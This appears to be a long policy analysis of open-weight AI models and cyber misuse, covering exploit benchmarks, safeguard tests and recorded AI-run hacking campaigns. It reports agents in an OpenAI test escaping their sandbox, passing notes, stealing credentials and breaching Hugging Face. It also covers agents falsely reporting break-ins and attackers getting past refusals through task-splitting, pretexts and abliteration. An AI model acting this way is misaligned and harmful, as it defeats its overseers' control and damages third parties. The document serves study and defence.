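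Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test, which used other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

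Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to Mythos, so it has commercial reasons to draw attention to a dangerous free alternative. But other testers also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open model.

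*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it to. Closed models use their memory in the same way, so this may not much affect how far open models trail them, but a high score on familiar software exaggerates how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

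### The patch-gap experiment

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a task closer to a real attack. Firefox is open source, so during the patch gap anyone can read Mozilla's security fixes, and a skilled person can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment testing whether an open model could do this for an attacker with little skill or money.

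The researchers gave the model an offline copy of each new Firefox version and only the information that was public when Mozilla released it. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

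The published fixes were not always enough. In one attempt, the model found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file, so it had to add further stages. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Attacks of this kind should now be harder until someone finds another flaw that can be used the same way.

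The $1,000 figure excludes preparation, so the experiment shows that an attack is cheap to repeat once someone has set it up. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Criminals might spend less because they could test their work on the real browser, but they would also have to design the procedure that specialists at Epoch AI designed for the model.

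GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 more trying. They don't regard this as good evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. K3.1 Pro's weights came out five days after the researchers published.

Ament and colleagues presented the task to the model as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise looked like a real attacker's. Neither the model nor any hosting company they used, including Z.ai itself, refused or intervened.

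### Tests of safeguards

A model's refusals depend heavily on how the user describes the task. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly criminal purpose, and it refused most of them. It kept refusing when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But when CAISI ran it as an agent and asked it to develop exploits, without mentioning crime, it never refused. K3 did not refuse such work either. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but usually agreed after a few more attempts. Deciding what to refuse is hard partly because defenders also build exploits, to check whether a flaw is serious, so the task alone doesn't show whether the user is an attacker.

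Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison with Claude is the finding that most needs independent checking, because Anthropic was testing its own product with attacks it had chosen. It is better established that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak, since the model also refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

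A technique called abliteration can remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether by finding the pattern in its internal activity that accompanies them and editing the weights to suppress it. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is six times the $200 it took for Llama 2 but still trivial for anyone able to run the model. CAISI therefore describes its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

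Some protections should last longer because the model's owner wants to keep them. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working for someone else. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted automatically refined attacks for longer than other open models, though not for as long as American closed models. Cheating businesses had easily hijacked small open models this way in the simulated markets, but GLM-5.2's results show that the weakness is not inherent to open weights.

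### Biology

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model is to answer more than how dangerous it is.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, as a well-funded attacker might, rewarding it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web. They called this malicious fine-tuning. The tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level for biology. A model at that level could, roughly, give substantial help to someone with only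 basic training who wanted to create a known threat. The tuned model was only slightly better at biology than other open models.

This is a better test than measuring refusals, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place. It also measured marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with models people could already get. But the reassuring result applied only to gpt-oss at the time of the test. OpenAI has treated its GPT-5 models as "High" in biology since August 2025 as a precaution, and in July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. Similar overall ability does not prove similar ability in biology, as K3's results in hacking show, but developers of newer open models still can't rely on OpenAI's result.

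### Copying without an owner

The evolutionary argument described earlier is much more serious if agents can get computing power and copy themselves without a person deciding that they should. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, software for controlling a computer and told them to copy themselves. Llama created a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and Qwen did so in nine of ten.

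But copying files and starting a program is the easy part. An agent without an owner would also have to find a machine, pay for it and keep running when people tried to stop it. RepliBench, a set of tests that researchers at AISI published in 2025, covers these steps too. The five closed and open models tested could rent a server from a cloud company and copy weights out of a poorly protected system, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. These models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what K3.1 Pro could do.

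The cost of computing is a more lasting obstacle. K3 needs at least 32 specialised chips. If each rents for $2 an hour, one installation would cost about $1,500 a day. The AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' real-money contest had made no profit after three days, even though people provided the accounts and starting money. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but worse at earning.

An agent could also steal computing power, so the hacking results matter here. K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself, but AISI's and CAISI's simulated network had no active defenders. The agent would also need to find machines with enough of the right chips, and the owners would probably notice slower chips or a higher electricity bill. A population of such agents would grow only if each copy, on average, set up more than one successor before somebody shut it down. None of these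 tests measured how many successors a copy would set up.

### What developers can do before release

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Whatever defenders fix during such a delay stays fixed, even if someone later modifies the model. But two weeks adds little to a lag of four to seven months, and the safeguards Z.ai strengthened during the delay did not hold up well.

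Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not make the models noticeably worse at other things. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of biological text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training.

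Filtering works less well for an agent that can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a web search would put it. The models they tested were also small. A much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data, and its owner might have far more than 300 million tokens to train it on.

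Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3 had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The filtered model still performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Moonshot's figures describe the model as released, and a buyer who trains it on examples of attacks might recover some of the lost ability. The strong programming skills that Moonshot left in place would make that easier.

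## Recorded misuse of AI at scale

Investigators' reports record what attackers have tried and which models they used, whereas laboratory tests show what a model could do for an attacker. The reports from 2025 and 2026 cover espionage, theft from online shops and fraud. Several of the attackers used open-weight models, but they might have managed just as well with another tool, so the reports don't prove that open release caused the harm.

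### What to compare

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. Anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse should take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe how much of this harm happens without open models.
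3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences, compared with older tools or closed models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against this list. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

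Kapoor and colleagues then applied the procedure to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence yet that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

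A simple formula shows what the fourth step requires. Suppose attackers using an open model cause *H* breaches. Without that model, a fraction *s* of them would have switched to another tool and been *r* times as successful with it. The open model then added

*H*(1 − *sr*)

breaches. If there were 100 breaches, 90% of the attackers would have switched, and switching would have left them 80% as successful, the model added 28. If all of them would have switched and done equally well, it added none. A full account would also subtract the breaches that defenders prevented by using the model. Investigators can often estimate *H*, but *s* and *r* describe what attackers would have done in other circumstances, and the evidence about that is mostly indirect.

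### Espionage with a closed model

The first large case involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and built software that used Claude to attack them.

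Claude looked for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. To get past Claude's safety training, the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a security firm testing a client's defences.

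The group broke into "a small number" of its targets. Claude invented some passwords and presented public information as secret, so its results needed checking.

The case suggests that *s* and *r* can be high for a well-resourced attacker, since this one got what it needed from a closed model. Because the model was closed, Anthropic was also able to ban accounts as it identified them over a ten-day investigation, and to warn victims. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how the story was told, and used the story to argue that defenders need Claude. But it was also admitting that spies had used its product, which it had little reason to make up.

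### Attackers who used open-weight models

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous attacker. The hacker sent commands over the messaging service Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that ran the model in a loop.

Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026. DeepSeek first downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online, one of them running a vulnerable version, but that installation's settings blocked the attack. DeepSeek then abandoned Langflow as not worth more effort and compared ten other types of product. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because programmers on GitHub had given the n8n exploit many stars. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations it could see in China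 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that didn't require a login, and none of the three had one.

The autonomous attacks compromised nobody. The same hacker, working by hand with conventional tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets in all, a success rate of about 3%, though the hacker had deleted another list of targets.

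The weights of DeepSeek's models are public, but the hacker used the models through DeepSeek's own online service, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused some requests and disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concludes that the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. In this case, how strictly each company policed its service mattered more than whether it had published weights. But if DeepSeek had been as strict as OpenAI, the hacker could still have run the model on rented machines.

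There were also signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the folders that held the exploits. Unit 42 found it notable that those folders matched the successful attacks, but it had no chat logs to show what Codex had done.

The security company Hunt.io found a more successful operation on five servers that an attacker had left open. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes SecFlow, the attacker's software for dividing an operation among AI agents. Some agents looked for weaknesses while others broke in or wrote reports. SecFlow could run them on Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen without changing the tasks.

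The attacker broke into the government offices of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, and took 822 staff account records and some patients' medical information. The attacker also gained full control of a university's campus-card database and accessed data on an educational AI platform. Other targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. The agents organised the work, but the break-ins relied on ordinary scripts, published exploits and leaked passwords.

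This is some of the best evidence available about *s*. An attacker who can swap DeepSeek for Claude by changing a setting would lose little time if DeepSeek disappeared. The evidence is weaker for *r*, because Hunt.io did not compare how well the agents performed on each model.

SecFlow's agents also misled one another. One reported, without good evidence, that it had broken into a system. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but later agents kept receiving tasks that assumed the break-in had worked.

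### One hacker and a hundred breaches

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge was able to watch several criminals run groups of agents because the criminals had left their control panels open to the internet. All of them used Cairn, a free program for solving problems with AI. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that the user gives the program a starting point, such as the address of a shop, and a goal, such as access to the shop's server. Each agent writes what it discovers on a blackboard that the other agents on the project can read, then decides what to try next. The user can add hints but doesn't have to.

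More than 20 of the open panels looked malicious. Fourteen appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator, who had started over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against online shops and payment systems. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that from 25 September this hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. The hacker described their preferred tactics to the agents in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland put the cost of the AI at about $5,000, or $50 per successful breach.

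That is a success rate of about 8%, at roughly $4 per attempt. A successful intrusion typically took 23 hours, so a hundred of them would take 2,300 hours if done one at a time. The campaign had been running for only about 500 hours, so on average at least four or five projects must have been under way at once. The real number was probably much higher, since failed attempts took time too. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers like this one as "AI agent babysitters", though this one seems to have supervised the agents very little.

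Fagerland, who has worked in computer security for nearly thirty years, was impressed by some of the agents' methods. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and discovered a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they got its server to run their commands.

The number of breaches comes mostly from the hacker's own records, and the cases above show that agents can report successes that never happened. Reuters examined the records and contacted victims. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed a breach of a separate website that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. The engine maker Cummins was investigating. Two smaller businesses confirmed that the hacker had got in. Reuters could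 not establish how much data the hacker had taken in total, so the "over 100 breaches" may include anything from a minor website to a shop's payment system.

The campaign appears to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and nobody has published a breakdown of how much it used each. How much difference the open model made may depend on price. Suppose relying on Claude alone would have raised the cost per breach from $50 to $500. A hacker with a fixed budget of $5,000 would then have managed 10 breaches instead of 100. But a hacker who expected each breach to bring in several thousand dollars would have paid the higher price. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that attackers can use open models of similar ability that cost less but may be harder to set up.

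In similar operations that autumn, one Cairn user stole a large number of card details and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three separate groups that misused the program. The security company Gambit reported in September that an attacker using AI agents had breached 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 card records. A month earlier, it found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial programming tool, to help break into seven organisations.

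| Operation | Models | Role of AI | Targets | Known breaches | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage, 2025 | Claude | 80–90% of the work | About 30 | "A small number" | Anthropic |
| Zhuhai hacker, autonomous attacks | DeepSeek | Nearly everything after the first command | Part of 460+ | 0 | Unit 42 |
| Zhuhai hacker, attacks by hand | Possibly Codex | Unclear | Part of 460+ | 14 | Unit 42 |
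| Governments and schools in Asia, 2026 | Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen | Organised the work and ran the tools | Six countries | At least 3 | Hunt.io |
| Online shops, 2026 | DeepSeek, Claude Code | Nearly everything | 1,200+ | 100+ | NorForge |

The table does not show which model is most dangerous, because the attackers chose different targets. An online shop with an outdated server is far easier to break into than a government agency. All four companies also benefit if customers take AI attacks seriously, because Anthropic sells a closed model and the other three sell security products or services. The Cairn case has the strongest outside support because Reuters checked the victims.

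### Counting attacks over time

Two cases are too few to establish a growth rate for AI attacks, and these two had different aims. The September 2025 attack had thirty targets and was a government's search for secrets. A year later, a thief targeted 1,200 shopping sites.

National totals avoid that problem but rarely show what caused the attacks. In October 2026, Norway's National Security Authority said that successful cyberattacks on the country had tripled in six months, according to Euronews' *Norway says 'successful' cyberattacks have tripled in last six months* (2026). The authority called the rapid growth of AI a "serious risk", but that warning is not an estimate of how many of the attacks involved AI. Some of the increase could come from better detection or more frequent reporting by victims.

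To measure the effect of open release on attacks, a country would have to count attacks the same way each year and record whether the attackers used AI and, if so, which model. Even then, the share of attacks involving open models would not show how many attacks those models added, because if open models became cheaper, criminals might switch to them from closed ones without carrying out any more attacks.

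### Fraud

Fraud leaves less detailed records than hacking, but the available cases suggest that closed or commercially hosted models are often good enough for fraudsters. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's security research group, draws on chat logs and other files left behind by attackers' AI tools. One set of logs came from a man building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of old addresses. The emails told recipients that their account was being updated, although many had probably never had one.

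The model at first described this as close to phishing. When the man claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his website, the model dropped its objection without checking and even supplied an innocent explanation for the suspicious names of his data files. It then wrote most of the code. The system was full of faults, many of which the model had introduced, and Gmail began to limit the man's mail.

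Most of the people Talos studied got past safeguards with similarly simple claims, for example that they owned the computers they wanted to attack. This raises *s* and *r* for closed models, because a safeguard that can be bypassed with such claims stops almost no one. OpenAI did block the Zhuhai hacker, however. Talos also saw one person give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which did the work. Open weights give an attacker like that a real advantage, because anyone can make an uncensored version of an open model.

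Attackers' skill still made a large difference. A man with little understanding of programming got a model to write software that would flood websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which he seemed to control already. The model started to object only after it had given him the basic tool, and he struggled to improve it. More skilled attackers built far more effective systems. Talos's findings therefore suggest that a released model adds most to the harm when the people using it are already skilled.

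Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing email filters catch many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. A better-written message adds little harm if the filter blocks it because of the sender's address.

### Sexual images

The clearest evidence that open release has increased harm concerns sexual images of real people. These images were made with image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions, not with agents.

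People made fake sexual images of real people with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram had used an older form of AI to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models let users fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person, and that once someone had shared the result, people with no skill could use it. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. Users could also easily remove the restrictions on open models, whereas developers of closed models could block requests for such images.

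In the formula, *s* or *r* was low. Many of these users would not have learned Photoshop, and closed services would have refused many of them. Because the models ran on ordinary laptops, no hosting company could stop the users.

Defenders can act against non-consensual intimate images and the model versions made specifically to produce them. Social networks can remove known images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several sites. Neither measure works well in encrypted chats. Kapoor and colleagues expected similar difficulties with AI-generated images of child abuse, which may overwhelm the police who investigate them.

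Their assessment dates from February 2024. Better safeguards on new open models would not change it much, because people can keep using the old ones.

### Biology and the forecast of a terrorist attack

None of the operations described above involved biology. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies which found that language models did not significantly increase access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also has to produce and spread the pathogen. The two studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they are poor evidence about an attacker in late 2026. The absence of recorded attacks is also weak evidence, because such attacks were already rare before AI.

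For now, the case for restricting open models because of biological risks depends on tests and forecasts. One forecast is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. Stephen Casper and at least three co-authors imagined that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack had happened, then asked which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it.

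The study ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Events could prove the predictions wrong, which makes them more useful than a general warning. But an attack like those in the scenarios is still hypothetical, and the study reports no new case of misuse.

### What investigators can and cannot see

The record probably undercounts attacks that used private copies of open models. Anthropic can search its customers' conversations but notes that it sees only the use of Claude. No company can similarly monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine. In June 2026, just after GLM-5.2 came out, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes the security executive Travis Lanham, who warned that an attacker could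 run it with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". That is true of the provider, but a victim can still notice an intruder on its network without knowing which model the attacker used.

Differences in detection can badly distort comparisons between recorded misuse of closed and open models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. If companies detect half of the first group and investigators identify only one in twenty of the second, the record will contain 50 closed-model attacks and 5 open-model ones, making it look as if attackers preferred closed models ten to one.

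Investigators also learn mostly about careless attackers. Hunt.io and NorForge found servers and panels that anyone could open. Unit 42 discovered the Zhuhai hacker because Hermes Agent, responding to a command, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's passwords, targets and logs. Fagerland saw no obvious sign of state-backed groups on the Cairn panels, but assumed that such groups would know how to secure their panels. So the known cases may make attackers look less competent than they are.

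Other biases work in the opposite direction. Security companies have more reason to publish an alarming case than a dull one. In the same Axios report, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-written attack software researchers had found wasn't very good. Failed attacks with poor software seldom make the news, so published success rates may be too high. Fagerland filtered out the Cairn panels that belonged to legitimate security testers, but their work looks much like a criminal's, and an outsider can easily misjudge a few panels.

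The attacks known to have used open-weight models do not show how much attackers gain from running such models privately. The Zhuhai hacker connected directly to DeepSeek's service, and at least some of SecFlow's settings pointed to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's own services. The shopping-site hacker had run up a bill for tokens, which suggests a paid service. These companies could have monitored the traffic and closed accounts, much as Anthropic did. Stricter rules for hosting companies might therefore have stopped some of these attacks without restricting the publication of weights, at least until the attackers set up their own copies.

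### Similar tools, separate attackers

None of these cases shows rival autonomous attackers interacting. Cairn's agents shared a blackboard only with agents working on the same project for the same person. The 14 panels probably belonged to one operator or group, though they at first looked like many attackers. SecFlow's agents worked for a single attacker and interfered with one another only by passing on a mistake.

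Agents working for rival attackers might break into the same server and try to lock each other out, as Anthropic's three programming agents did in the laboratory. One criminal's agents might also steal what another's had collected. Investigators with detailed logs from several operations reported no such encounters. But some could have gone unrecognised, because an agent that finds a changed password can't easily tell whether the owner or another hacker changed it.

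Two cases offer some evidence for one part of the critics' selection argument. The Zhuhai hacker apparently chose the most permissive model, and the person in Talos's logs abandoned a model that refused for one that didn't. A model can therefore lose criminal users by being restrained. But in both cases a person made the choice, and for a criminal purpose, so they are little evidence of how ordinary businesses would choose. No one observed successful attack agents spreading because other criminals copied them.

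Attackers who use similar models may also make similar choices without communicating. DeepSeek picked its n8n exploit partly because it was popular on GitHub. If thousands of agents choose exploits this way, they will turn to the same few flaws at about the same time. Defenders could then predict which flaws to fix first, but anyone slow to fix them would face many attackers at once.

The known cases fit the simpler argument about many holders better than the argument about competing agents. One person with $5,000 accounted for most of the malicious panels that Fagerland found, and for over 100 breaches. That person could have done the same if there had been no other criminal agents to compete with.

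## Evidence on whether open access helps defenders

Supporters of open release answer cases like the Cairn breaches by arguing that defenders can use the same models to repair software first. To repair a flaw, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix, distribute the fix, and install it on every affected machine. An attacker needs only the first two steps. A model that speeds up only those two may therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if both use it equally well.

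### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The best figures on repair come from work with a closed model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

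| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Some reports skipped the outside review, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers.

On 22 May, the same count had stood at 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to a copy of the figures on Openwall (2026), a computer security site. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. That somewhat overstates the backlog, since some reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

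Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably leaves out unpatched flaws, since they have no repair time yet. At the time of the update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Open weights affect each step differently. They help both attackers and defenders find flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of finding flaws. According to SC Media UK, Semgrep, which ran one of those tests, cautioned that it had done only one run on one dataset with one type of flaw. Defenders have one advantage here because they can search their own software before releasing it.

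Confirming flaws is harder for defenders, who have to deal with every false alarm, while an attacker can ignore all but the flaws that work. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A model that can build a working exploit makes checking easier, since the exploit proves that the flaw is real, but this is also the ability that attackers most want.

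AI most clearly favours defenders in writing fixes. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. An open model could do similar work, though nobody has published a comparable count for one. Attackers gain nothing from a draft fix, but they can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, as Epoch AI did with Firefox.

AI has helped less with the last two steps, distributing and installing updates. Administrators still have to test an update, schedule it and sometimes restart important machines. OpenAI had fallen behind on updates in July 2026, when AI agents used a recent, publicly known flaw in Linux to take control of one of its research machines. Those agents were part of a series of tests that had already led to a much more serious breach at another company.

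### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not plan to release, could exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

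According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. One asked the others to upload a file it couldn't find. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

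The agents found another way out within two days. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where agents in other test runs could use them. Over the next three days, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands. They ran code in 41 of the programs that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

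Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also read some search query records. The company found no tampering with public models.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. It has since accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

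Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's investigation first sent the attack logs to leading closed models through their commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

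Open weights helped a defender respond to an attack, but the help came late. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion, using language models to sort its security alerts, and noze reports that the company failed to connect those alerts while the attack was under way. GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation but did not prevent the breach.

Closed models need not refuse such work either. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access (OpenAI, 2026). With that access earlier, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would have had to send sensitive logs to another company. *When guardrails go wrong* presents the case as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more cautious, writing that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders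 to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

Keeping the attacking models' weights private did not prevent the breach, but it helped OpenAI end the danger. By 25 July, the company had stopped all use of the research model and its derivatives, which no developer could do with a model that people had downloaded. The breach is also evidence against the hope that agents will restrain one another. Agents in separate test runs shared passwords and tools and worked out how to settle conflicts, in ways that harmed an outsider. They all came from one developer, though, and rival companies' agents might have behaved differently.

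### Early access or open release

Glasswing's results suggest that large software makers can find many flaws with early access alone. In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic has not published how many flaws the partners fixed in total, so their overall repair rate is unknown.

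The partners' head start lasted only about 20 weeks, counting from the launch in April. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to produce comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

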